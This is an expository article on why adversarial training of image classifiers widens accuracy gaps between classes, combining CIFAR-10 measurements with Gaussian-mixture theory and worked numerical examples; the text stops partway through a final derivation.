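# Why adversarial training widens accuracy gaps between classes: the theoretical explanations

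## Adversarial training and the gap between classes

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the model's answer. It is the most widely used defence against such changes in image recognition, but it protects some classes better than others. A model that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object may withstand attack on most pictures of cars but few pictures of cats, even when it learned from equally many of each. Adversarial training also widens the accuracy gap between classes on unaltered pictures. Researchers usually call this the "robust fairness" problem, and they have proposed several theories to explain it.

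### Classifiers, attacks and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents an image as a sequence of numbers, so each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most measurements in this field use the CIFAR-10 dataset, whose colour images have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into labelled regions. The decision boundary consists of the surfaces where the label changes, and a point's margin is its distance to that boundary.

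Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until it labels a set of known examples well. Standard training uses these examples unchanged. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each set divided equally among ten classes, so unequal numbers of examples can't explain differences in accuracy between classes on this dataset.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to push it across the decision boundary, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest alteration the attacker may make, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from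 0 to 255. People seldom notice a change of that size. The training and test budgets are often equal but can differ.

Adversarial training fits the classifier to the worst altered version of each example. In symbols, it looks for the model f that achieves

minimum over f of E [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and E is the average over the data. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses the model's parameters to minimize the average of that maximum. PGD (projected gradient descent) training approximates the inner maximum by taking small steps that each raise the loss, moving the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input.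 TRADES splits the loss into one term for mistakes on the clean input and another for the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs. A weight sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

### Two kinds of error and three measures of the gap

The clean error of a class is the share of its unperturbed examples that the classifier gets wrong. Its robust error is the share that the classifier gets wrong under at least one perturbation within the budget. This includes the examples it gets wrong without any perturbation, so robust error is never lower than clean error. The difference between the two is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push across it.

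Researchers can't test every perturbation of an image, so they report the error under a particular attack. Because stronger attacks find more failures, robustness figures from different papers are comparable only when the attacks match. Many recent papers use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

The simplest measure of the class gap is the difference in accuracy between two classes, usually the best and the worst. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 71.9% on "ship" and 21.2% on "cat", a gap of 50.7 percentage points. This measure ignores the other eight classes, and the gap can shrink only because the best class got worse.

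Worst-class accuracy avoids the second defect. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the corresponding worst-class robust error as the largest, over all classes, of the probability that an attacked example of that class receives a wrong label. Worst-class accuracy matters most where a single weak class is dangerous, as "pedestrian" would be for a self-driving car. But it depends on the general level of performance as well as the gap, and with many classes it can fall close to zero. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Jin and colleagues found a worst-class robust accuracy of 1% after both PGD training and TRADES.

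Zhi and colleagues also report the variance across classes, which is the average squared distance of all the class accuracies from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points.

### A simplified model of the data

Photographs are too complicated for exact calculation, so many of the theories replace them with a Gaussian mixture, a model of data in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points with its own centre and spread. In one dimension, one class is centred at −m and the other at +m, where m is the half-separation, or half the distance between the centres. The spread of a class is its standard deviation σ. About 68% of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the centre and about 95% within two.

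Suppose the decision boundary sits at a point b between the centres, and the classifier assigns everything above b to the class at +m. That class then loses the part of its cloud that falls below b. The normal tail function Φ gives the size of the loss. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z. The boundary is (m − b)/σ standard deviations away from the centre at +m, so the class has a clean error of

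Φ(−(m − b)/σ)

For a normally distributed class, the error is 15.9% when the boundary is one standard deviation from the class centre, 2.3% at two, and 0.13% at three. The theories measure a class centre's margin in standard deviations because the error depends on the class's spread as well as the distance to the boundary. A boundary 2 units from the centre gives an error of 2.3% if σ is 1 and 15.9% if σ is 2. The margin can also be calculated from the error, so a clean error of 10% means the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre.

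The same formula holds in higher dimensions when the boundary is flat and each cloud is equally wide in every direction, because only a point's position along the line perpendicular to the boundary affects its label.

### The figures of 2021

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) were among the first to describe the problem, in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 twice, once with standard training and once with PGD training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They tested both models on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget. The table lists the classes in order of their clean error after standard training.

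| Class | Clean error, standard training (%) | Clean error, PGD training (%) | Robust error, PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 |
| deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 |
| horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 |
| frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 |
| truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 |
| plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

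Adversarial training raised the clean error on "cat" from 11.3% to 34.8% and on "car" from 1.8% to 6.1%, widening the gap between the two classes from 9.5 points to 28.7. (The paper's running text gives 32.8% for "cat" after adversarial training, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.) Across all ten classes, the standard deviation of the clean error rose from 2.8 points to 9.2.

After standard training, by contrast, robust error was 100% in every class because the attack succeeded on every test image, so there was no robust gap between classes. PGD training reduced robust error by 17.3 points on "cat", to 82.7%, and by 65.7 points on "car", to 34.3%, which opened a gap of 48.4 points. The initial gap was zero partly because of the test, since an attack budget large enough to defeat the standard model on every image hides any differences in margin the classes already had.

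Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found an accuracy gap between classes after standard training and a larger one after adversarial training. Xu and colleagues, who studied the question in parallel, wrote that the disparity does not exist in models trained only on clean data, but their own table shows that such a model already had about six times as much clean error on "cat" as on "car".

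Benz and colleagues also tested whether the pattern came from the network or the data. For each model, they measured how far each class's accuracy was from the average, then compared these profiles between models using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two profiles have the same shape. On CIFAR-10, the similarity stayed above 0.93 across several network designs and above 0.97 across changes of optimiser, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. The hard classes, those with higher error than the others under standard training, are therefore largely the same whatever the network. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the dataset, but does not show which property of the dataset is responsible.

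Xu and colleagues also saw the gap widen with a larger network, with ℓ2 budgets and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, the clean error rose from 6.1% to 19.8% for the digit 8 and from 2.7% to 6.2% for the digit 1.

### More recent models

Robust models have improved considerably since then, including on the weak classes, but those classes still lag behind. Under AutoAttack, Jin and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 47.4% and a worst-class accuracy of 12.9% for a PreAct-ResNet18 after PGD training. A much larger network, trained with a million additional synthetic images, reached 63.3% on average and 35.1% on its worst class. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes and reports robust accuracies of 67.6% and 36.0%, respectively, after PGD training.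 The hard classes are bird, cat, deer, dog and frog, which also have the five highest robust errors in the 2021 table.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) is the broadest class-by-class audit. It examines 22 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking, 17 of them for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Most of these models date from 2019 to 2021, so the audit covers a wider range of training methods than the first papers did but not the newest systems. It also measures robustness differently. For each image, it subtracts the model's confidence in the strongest wrong label from its confidence in the correct one, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by a constant of about 1.25. The result is a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 change an attacker needs, so the class averages estimate margin rather than error rates.

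"Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" was the strongest in ten. Two of the ImageNet models had respectable average scores but at least one class whose score rounded to 0.000.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to have larger gaps. This is true of the difference between the highest and lowest class scores, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 on CIFAR-10, but it is much less clear in relative terms. If every class score doubled, the difference would double too, even though the ratios between classes stayed the same. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, corrects for this by dividing by the mean, and in the same audit it tends to be lower in the more robust models. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest RobustBench accuracy has a difference of 0.333 and a Gini coefficient of 0.135, while a 2019 model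 that ranks near the bottom has values of 0.234 and 0.327. The audit is therefore good evidence that the same classes stay weak across training methods, but it offers only weak support for the claim that greater robustness by itself makes classes more unequal. It also includes no models from standard training, so it cannot show what adversarial training changed.

### Is the gap a by-product of lower accuracy?

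The choice between absolute and relative gaps also matters for the 2021 figures, because adversarial training lowers overall accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026) still found this drop in *VanillaBench*, where the clean accuracy of 96 robust CIFAR-10 models was on average 7.6 points lower than that of standard models of the same or a closely related design. Even the most robust model in that collection, with 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, trails the best standard model by 5.9 points on clean images.

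When all errors go up, the differences between them tend to go up too. In Xu and colleagues' table, the mean clean error rose from 5.8% to 16.2%, a factor of 2.8. Multiplying every class's original error by that factor would have produced a gap of about 26.7 points between "cat" and "car", close to the 28.7 they measured. For this pair of classes, at least, a proportional increase in error accounts for nearly all of the gap.

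Other pairs fit less well. "Horse" and "deer" began at 5.2% and 6.1%, a difference well within sampling noise for 1,000 test images per class, but ended at 9.8% and 20.8%, which no single multiplier would produce.

Xu and colleagues asked whether the larger gap between classes results only from lower average accuracy, or whether adversarial training itself affects classes unequally. Experiments on CIFAR-10 cannot easily separate the two explanations, because the average and the gap change together there. They therefore studied a Gaussian mixture designed so that adversarial training hardly changes the average clean error, and examined whether the gap would still widen.

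## How one perturbation budget takes different shares of each class's margin

An attack with a fixed budget moves every example the same distance towards a flat decision boundary, whichever class the example belongs to. How much accuracy a class loses depends on how many of its correctly classified examples lie within that distance of the boundary. For a Gaussian mixture, the distance and the loss both have exact formulas. These imply that if the boundary stays where standard training put it, the compact class, which has the smaller variance, loses more accuracy than the spread class.

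### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, then adds the results and a constant c. This gives the score w·x + c, where w is the list of weights, and the classifier chooses a label from the score's sign. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input x. For an example of the class with positive scores, the attacker wants this change to be as negative as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget they can alter every number by up to ε, so they lower each number that has a positive weight and raise each number that has a negative one. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget the best move is straight against w, and the score falls by ε‖w‖₂. The general formula for the fall is

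ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has size 1 in the attacker's norm. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) derives this from Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on such products. It follows, as Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state, that an attacker can flip a label exactly when ε‖w‖* is at least as large as the score, ignoring its sign. The vulnerable inputs therefore fill a band of constant width on either side of the boundary.

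If the weights are 3 and 4 and the budget is 0.1, the score falls by 0.5 under an ℓ2 attack and by 0.7 under an ℓ∞ attack. Dividing by ‖w‖₂, which is 5, converts these into straight-line distances of 0.1 and 0.14. In general, an ℓ∞ budget of ε corresponds to a distance of ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ranges from ε, when the classifier uses a single input, to √d·ε, when it uses all d inputs equally. For a CIFAR-10 image with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 corresponds to a distance between 0.03 and 1.74.

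*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) compares two problems in which every class has a standard deviation of 1 and a centre 6 units from the best boundary, so the clean errors are identical and tiny. In the first problem, the difference between the classes is spread evenly across all d inputs, while in the second, a single input carries all of it. An ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d removes the whole margin in the first problem, so no classifier can beat guessing. In the second, the same budget removes only 6/√d of the 6 units. With 3,072 inputs, that is about 0.11 units, and the robust error stays below one in a hundred million.

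The equal shift is only an approximation for neural networks, because their boundaries are curved. *FaiR-N* (2020) points out that the exact distance to such a boundary can be intractable. A common estimate divides the difference between two class outputs by the size of the difference between their gradients, which describe how fast the outputs change with the input. This estimate treats the network as linear around each example, but the gradients vary between examples. Classes in a real network could therefore differ in robustness because the same budget changes their scores by different amounts, which cannot happen in the linear model.

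### Clean error plus boundary error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced TRADES, and *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) use the term boundary error for the difference between robust error and clean error. Xu and colleagues apply the resulting split to each class separately:

robust error of a class = clean error of the class + boundary error of the class

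For a linear classifier, a class's boundary error is the share of its examples that lie on the correct side of the boundary but within a straight-line distance ε of it.

Subtracting a class's clean error from its robust error gives its boundary error. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 figures, the robust gap of 48.4 points between "cat" and "car" after PGD training consists of a 28.7-point difference in clean error and a 19.7-point difference in boundary error. Clean and boundary error don't always rank the classes the same way. "Cat" has the highest clean error, but "deer" has the highest boundary error, at 53.9% against 47.9% for "cat". "Dog" has more than twice the clean error of "frog", yet their boundary errors are almost equal, at 39.5% and 38.9%.

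An experiment by Xu and colleagues also suggests that clean error and boundary error are distinct. When they gave more weight in training to the classes that were doing badly, the worst class's clean error fell from 33.8% to 22.5%, but its boundary error fell only from 55.9% to 54.2%. Enlarging the perturbation budget used in training for the weak classes reduced boundary error more.

In a related plot, *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) shows the share of each class's examples that lie farther than a distance τ from the boundary, as τ varies. In its toy dataset, the curve for one of three classes drops much faster than the others because that class as a whole lies closer to a boundary. If only correctly classified examples count toward that share, the height of each curve at τ is the class's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of τ.

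### The cost in standard deviations

As before, a class with standard deviation σ whose centre lies a distance M inside the boundary has a clean error of Φ(−M/σ). Under attack every example behaves as if it were ε closer to the boundary, so the robust error is

Φ(−(M − ε)/σ)

The attack reduces the margin of the compact class's centre from M/σ to M/σ − ε/σ standard deviations. For a class whose standard deviation is k times as large, the reduction is ε/(kσ). The error formulas of Xu and colleagues contain the same two terms, ε/σ and ε/(kσ), multiplied by √d because the attack is ℓ∞ and the weights are equal.

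The difference in robust error can be large even when two classes have the same clean error. If two Gaussian classes have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and each centre is two of its own standard deviations from the boundary, both have a clean error of 2.3%. A shift of 1 unit towards the boundary leaves the compact class with a margin of one standard deviation and a robust error of 15.9%. The spread class keeps a margin of 1.5 standard deviations and has a robust error of 6.7%.

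A widely scattered class has some examples near the boundary, but they are spread so thinly that a band of fixed width contains few of them. The examples of a compact class are close together, so once the band reaches them, each small increase in the budget brings many more inside it.

### A worked example

An invented one-dimensional example illustrates the effect with two equally frequent, normally distributed classes. The compact class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The spread ratio k and the half-separation m are therefore both 2. The attack budget is 1. The example's figures are calculated directly, not taken from a published experiment.

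Standard training looks for the boundary b with the lowest average clean error. At that point, a small movement of the boundary gains for one class exactly what it loses for the other, so the two bell curves have the same height there:

φ(b + 2) = ½ φ((b − 2)/2)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Taking logarithms gives 3b² + 20b + 6.45 = 0, and the solution between the two centres is b = −0.34.

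The boundary is closer to the compact class's centre because the spread class's points extend farther from their own centre. Measured from its centre, the compact class has a margin of 1.66 units, or 1.66 standard deviations, and a clean error of 4.8%. The spread class has a larger margin of 2.34 units, but this is only 1.17 standard deviations, so its clean error is 12.1%. This makes it the hard class, with a clean error 7.3 points higher. Xu and colleagues' general formula for the best linear classifier gives the same two margins.

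Now let the attacker loose on this classifier without retraining it.

| Test budget | Robust error, compact class (%) | Robust error, spread class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean error) | 4.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| 1.5 | 43.6 | 33.7 |

A perturbation budget of 1 takes up 60% of the margin at the compact class's centre and 43% at the spread class's centre. It adds 20.6 points of boundary error to the compact class and 13.0 to the spread class, which brings the error of both to about 25%. The gap between them closes at a budget of 0.98, and at larger budgets the compact class has the higher error.

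A very small budget raises both classes' error by almost the same amount. A budget of 0.1 adds 1.1 points for the compact class and 1.0 for the spread class. Standard training places the boundary where the two bell curves have equal height, and for a small ε each class's boundary error is roughly ε times that height. The boundary errors diverge only as the band widens, because the compact class's curve rises more steeply towards its centre.

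In this model, attacking a standard classifier narrows the accuracy gap between a compact class and a spread-out one. If adversarial training widens the gap, it must be by moving the decision boundary. The 2021 measurements can't show whether the narrowing occurs, because the attack fooled the standard classifier on every image.

The example also simplifies adversarial attacks. A compact-class example at −1 moves to 0 under attack, where an input is more than twice as likely to belong to the spread class. Predicting the spread class there still counts as a robust error because the original label is the compact class. Vilucchio and colleagues call such an attack inconsistent. A consistent attack, by their definition, must leave the true class score unchanged, which is impossible in one dimension because any movement brings the input closer to one class or the other. By contrast, a change of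 8/255 to a photograph hardly ever changes whether it shows a cat or a dog. The one-dimensional model describes how a budget uses up margin, but it cannot represent attacks that exploit a classifier's reliance on irrelevant details.

### Why robust training behaves like standard training on closer classes

Adversarial training puts the boundary where the average robust error is lowest. With centres at −m and +m, the robust errors at a boundary b are

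compact class: Φ(−(b + m − ε)/σ)

spread class: Φ(−(m − ε − b)/(kσ))

Without the attacker, and with the centres moved inward to −(m − ε) and +(m − ε), the clean errors at b are the same two expressions. The average error at every b is therefore the same in both problems, so they have the same best boundary. This means adversarial training with half-separation m finds the boundary that standard training would find with half-separation m − ε. In the worked example, that is the standard boundary for centres at −1 and +1, which lies at about 0.24, nearer to the spread class than before.

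Only the robust errors carry over directly. The real centres are still at −m and +m, so calculating the adversarially trained classifier's clean errors requires adding each class's ε/σ or ε/(kσ) standard deviations back to its margin.

Xu and colleagues use this substitution to find their robust boundary. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which studies how the distance between classes affects the gap, applies it to centres at η and −αη in every input. It first shifts the classes and the boundary together until the centres are symmetric about zero, which leaves every error unchanged. It then subtracts ε from half the distance between the centres, (1 + α)η/2.

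The substitution also works for distributions that aren't bell-shaped. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derive a condition that the best robust boundary b in one dimension must satisfy for general smooth class distributions. The left-hand class's density at b − ε, multiplied by that class's frequency, must equal the right-hand class's density at b + ε, multiplied by its frequency. This is the ordinary condition for the best boundary after each class has moved ε towards the other. Because the condition includes the frequencies, the substitution holds for classes of unequal size too.

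*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) shows a similar effect for finite datasets. It studies the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible. When the attack perturbs the one input feature that carries the class signal, the robust version of this classifier is the ordinary version trained on shifted data, in which the full separation between the classes shrinks from r to r − 2ε.

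### When the substitution fails

The budget ε must be smaller than the half-separation m. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) analyzes two equally frequent classes with equal spread σ. While ε is below m, the best boundary stays at the midpoint and each class has robust error Φ(−(m − ε)/σ), so no gap opens. Once ε reaches m, no classifier has lower robust error than one that gives every input the same label, which is wrong half the time. For any larger budget, the midpoint boundary's robust error exceeds one half.

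The substitution also assumes a single flat boundary. The same paper proves that when the spreads are unequal, the best unrestricted classifier in one dimension has two thresholds, because the wider bell curve is higher again far out on the compact side. In the worked example, the second threshold is −6.33, the other solution of the quadratic equation. The classes lie in the opposite order there, so the attack has the same effect as increasing the half-separation to m + ε, and a budget of 1 moves this threshold out to −9.22. Leaving it out makes almost no difference in one dimension, since only about 16 in a million spread-class examples lie below −6.33.

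Restricting the classifier to flat boundaries matters far more in many dimensions. With 3,072 input dimensions, nearly all examples of a compact class with standard deviation 1 lie about 55 units from their centre. Examples of a spread class with standard deviation 2 lie at least about 111 units from that centre. A spherical boundary would separate the two classes almost perfectly, so the clean accuracy gap in the high-dimensional version of this model exists only because the classifier has to be linear.

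Finally, the best direction for the weights must be the same with and without the attack. This always holds in one dimension, where there is only one direction. It also holds in the model of Xu and colleagues, where every input has the same class signal η and the same noise, because equal weights are best in both cases. Fixing ‖w‖₂ also fixes the spread of each class along w, so the best weights are those that put the centres farthest apart. For positive weights, half the distance between the centres is η times the sum of the weights, or (η − ε) times that sum under attack. Equal weights maximize the sum, and therefore the distance, provided ε is less than η.

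If some input features have a class signal weaker than ε, the attacker can cancel it, and the robust classifier ignores those features while the standard one still uses them. The classifier's direction can also change when noise is stronger in some directions than others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the best robust direction against an ℓ2 attacker as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ when the classes share the same noise pattern. Here μ points from the midpoint to a class centre, Σ is the noise covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the budget. If noise is equal in all directions, the best direction stays along μ. Otherwise the boundary generally rotates as the budget grows, so replacing m with m − ε along the old direction gives the wrong answer.

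## Classes with unequal spread

Xu and colleagues proved that, for two equally frequent Gaussian classes with different spreads, adversarial training moves the decision boundary towards the class with the larger spread. That class already has the higher clean error after standard training, so the move raises its error further and lowers the other class's error. The gap in clean error can therefore widen while the average clean error changes little.

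### The model

The model has d inputs. Each input has mean −η in the compact class and +η in the spread class. The noise is independent across inputs, with standard deviation σ in the compact class and kσ in the spread class, where k is greater than 1. (The paper writes K for this ratio and describes it as a difference in variance, but its formulas use it as a ratio of standard deviations.) The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget smaller than η.

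Xu and colleagues also assume that standard training finds the linear classifier with the lowest average clean error, and that adversarial training finds the one with the lowest average robust error. Sampling noise and imperfect optimization therefore do not affect the result.

Equal weights are best with and without the attack, so training only determines where the boundary crosses the line through the two centres. Along this line, half the distance between the centres is m = √d·η, and an ℓ∞ attack moves each example by √d times its budget. From here on, ε means the distance the attack moves an example, which equals the budget when d = 1.

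### Where standard training puts the boundary

With the compact class centred at −m and the spread class at +m, the average clean error is lowest, as in the worked example, at the boundary b where the two bell curves have equal height:

φ((b + m)/σ) = (1/k) φ((m − b)/(kσ))

Let u be the compact class's margin in its own standard deviations, (b + m)/σ, and v the spread class's margin in its own, (m − b)/(kσ). The height φ(z) is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so taking logarithms gives

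u² − v² = 2 ln k

The distances from the boundary to the two centres must also add up to 2m, so u + kv = 2m/σ. Solving the two equations together gives the boundary:

b = [k√(4m² + 2(k² − 1)σ² ln k) − (k² + 1)m] / (k² − 1)

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues expresses the same solution as two clean errors. With A = 2m/((k² − 1)σ) and q = 2 ln k/(k² − 1), they are

compact class: Φ(A − k√(A² + q))

spread class: Φ(−kA + √(A² + q))

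The class with the larger spread always has the higher error, because its margin is smaller by (k + 1)(√(A² + q) − A) standard deviations. This difference is positive because q is positive whenever k exceeds 1.

### Why the compact class comes out ahead

The two classes have equal clean errors only when their margins are equal, u = v. At that boundary, the compact class's curve is k times as high as the spread class's, because a bell curve k times as wide is 1/k as high. Moving the boundary slightly towards the spread class would therefore correct k compact-class examples for every spread-class example it lost, reducing the average error. The average error is lowest farther in that direction, where the curves are equally high and the exchange is one for one.

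In the worked example, where m and k are both 2 and σ is 1, a boundary at −0.67 would give both classes a clean error of 9.1%. Standard training puts the boundary at −0.34, which lowers the average error to 8.5% but gives the two classes different errors, 4.8% and 12.1%.

The advantage depends on how far apart the classes are. Since u² − v² is the product of u − v and u + v, the difference between the margins is

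u − v = 2 ln k / (u + v)

The numerator depends only on the spread ratio, so as the classes move closer together and the sum of the margins shrinks, the difference between the margins grows. Adversarial training sets the boundary as if the classes were closer together, with half-separation m − ε, so it gives the compact class a larger advantage.

### What adversarial training changes

Theorem 2 gives the clean errors after adversarial training. It replaces A with B = 2(m − ε)/((k² − 1)σ) and then gives each class back the part of its margin that the attack had used up:

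compact class: Φ(B − k√(B² + q) − ε/σ)

spread class: Φ(−kB + √(B² + q) − ε/(kσ))

Corollary 1 compares these errors with those in Theorem 1 and shows that adversarial training lowers clean error for the compact class and raises it for the spread class. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 figures, however, clean error rose for every class.

To prove the corollary, Xu and colleagues differentiate the boundary's position with respect to the separation. Each unit of budget moves the boundary at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) units towards the spread class, which is a third of a unit when k is 2. They also state that the boundary stays on the compact class's side of the midpoint, but this is not true in general. In the worked example, it fails once the budget exceeds about 0.64. This error does not affect the corollary, which depends only on the direction of the movement.

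The clean gap widens for two reasons. In the worked example, the compact class's margin after standard training is 0.49 standard deviations larger than the spread class's. First, with a training budget of 1, the difference under attack rises to 0.86, because the logarithmic term has a larger effect when the separation is smaller. Second, removing the attack adds one standard deviation to the compact class's margin but only half of one to the spread class's, so the difference on clean inputs reaches 1.36.

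### The worked example after retraining

The next table compares three boundaries in the worked example, using a test budget of 1 for the robust errors. The figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from a published experiment.

| Boundary | Clean error, compact (%) | Clean error, spread (%) | Robust error, compact (%) | Robust error, spread (%) | Average robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
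| −0.67 (equal clean errors) | 9.1 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 20.2 | 28.6 |
| −0.34 (standard training) | 4.8 | 12.1 | 25.5 | 25.1 | 25.3 |
| 0.24 (adversarial training, ε = 1) | 1.3 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 23.0 |

Adversarial training lowers the average robust error by only 2.3 points. The compact class's robust error falls by 14.7 points while the spread class's rises by 10.0, so the gap between them grows from almost nothing to about 24 points. Nearly three-quarters of this gap is a difference in clean error. The rest is a difference in boundary error, which was larger in the compact class before retraining but is now larger in the spread class, at 16.2% against 9.5%.

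The CIFAR-10 results left open whether the clean gap widens only because overall accuracy falls. In this model, most of the widening comes from errors shifting from one class to the other. The average clean error rises from 8.5% to 10.1%. If both classes' errors had risen by the same factor, the clean gap would have widened from 7.3 points to 8.6, but it reaches 17.6.

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) derived the same boundaries in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* while studying whether forcing a classifier to treat groups equally makes it easier to attack. In their theory the groups are the two classes, and a fair classifier has the same clean error on both. They proved that the fair boundary lies closest to the compact class's centre, the standard boundary farther away and the robust boundary farther still, as in the table. The average robust error falls in the same order.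 The proof requires k to be below a limit set by the separation and the budget. In the worked example, that limit is 3.

Tran and colleagues conclude that fairness and robustness cannot be achieved together in this task, which is true if fairness means equal clean errors and robustness means the lowest possible average robust error. Equal robust errors are still possible, since a boundary at −0.33 gives both classes a robust error of 25.2%, which is 2.3 points above the lowest possible average. The robust gap in this model is therefore largely a result of minimizing average robust error, because accepting a slightly higher average would remove it.

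### How much the spread ratio matters

The gap depends strongly on k. The values in the next table are again calculated directly, with the centres still at −2 and 2, the compact class's standard deviation still at 1, and a training budget of 1.

| Spread ratio k | Clean gap, standard training (points) | Clean gap, adversarial training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
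| 2 | 7.3 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 30.1 |

When the classes have equal spread, the logarithmic term is zero and the boundary stays at the midpoint. In this model, adversarial training can therefore only enlarge a gap that a difference in spread has already produced.

Xu and colleagues illustrated the theory with simulated data in two dimensions. They centred the compact class at (−2, −2) with variance 1 and the spread class at (2, 2) with variance 2, so k was about 1.41. They fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, and a perceptron with one layer, a small neural network that can draw a curved boundary. They trained each with standard training and with adversarial training at a budget of 0.5. For both, the standard version made more mistakes on the spread class, and adversarial training moved the boundary closer to that class.

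The paper plots these results without giving error rates. The formulas predict a very small effect for this set-up. The compact class's clean error should fall from 0.8% to 0.5% and the spread class's should rise from 1.1% to 1.5%, widening the gap from about 0.4 points to 1.0. The simulation therefore supports the predicted direction of change but gives little evidence on whether unequal spread could produce gaps as large as those on CIFAR-10.

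### Does the effect depend on a straight boundary?

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, call the model a toy example because it fixes particular means, variances and an attack norm. Their analysis gives both classes the same covariance, or pattern of noise. A linear classifier then has the lowest clean error of any classifier, so requiring a straight boundary does not increase this error. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that a linear classifier also has the lowest robust error under an ℓ2 attack, provided that the class centres differ along the directions in which the noise is weakest.

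Unequal spread breaks the shared-covariance condition, so the best unrestricted classifier has a curved boundary, or two thresholds in one dimension. The gap that Xu and colleagues found might come from fitting a straight boundary to data that need a different one.

This is not the explanation in one dimension. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* finds the lowest robust error that a classifier of any shape can reach. It pairs examples from opposite classes that lie no more than 2ε apart. An attacker can move both examples in a pair to their midpoint, where the classifier must give both the same label and so gets one wrong. If the classes are equally frequent, the average robust error is therefore at least half the share of each class that can be paired.

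For two Gaussians with unequal spreads, the paper divides the line into five regions and pairs the examples region by region. This gives a lower limit on robust error that a classifier with two thresholds matches, so no classifier can do better. In the worked example, about 46% of each class can be paired, which gives a minimum average robust error of 23.0%. The single boundary at 0.24 has the same error to one decimal place, because the second threshold lies so far out that almost no examples fall beyond it. Allowing classifiers of any shape would leave the 24-point robust gap essentially unchanged.

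A more demanding test removes the distance between the centres altogether. If both classes have the same centre, the best classifier assigns an interval around it to the compact class and everything outside to the spread class. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives a formula for how this interval changes with the budget. For equally frequent classes with standard deviations of σ and kσ, the interval extends a distance h on either side of the centre, where

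h = [(k² + 1)ε + k√(4ε² + 2(k² − 1)σ² ln k)] / (k² − 1)

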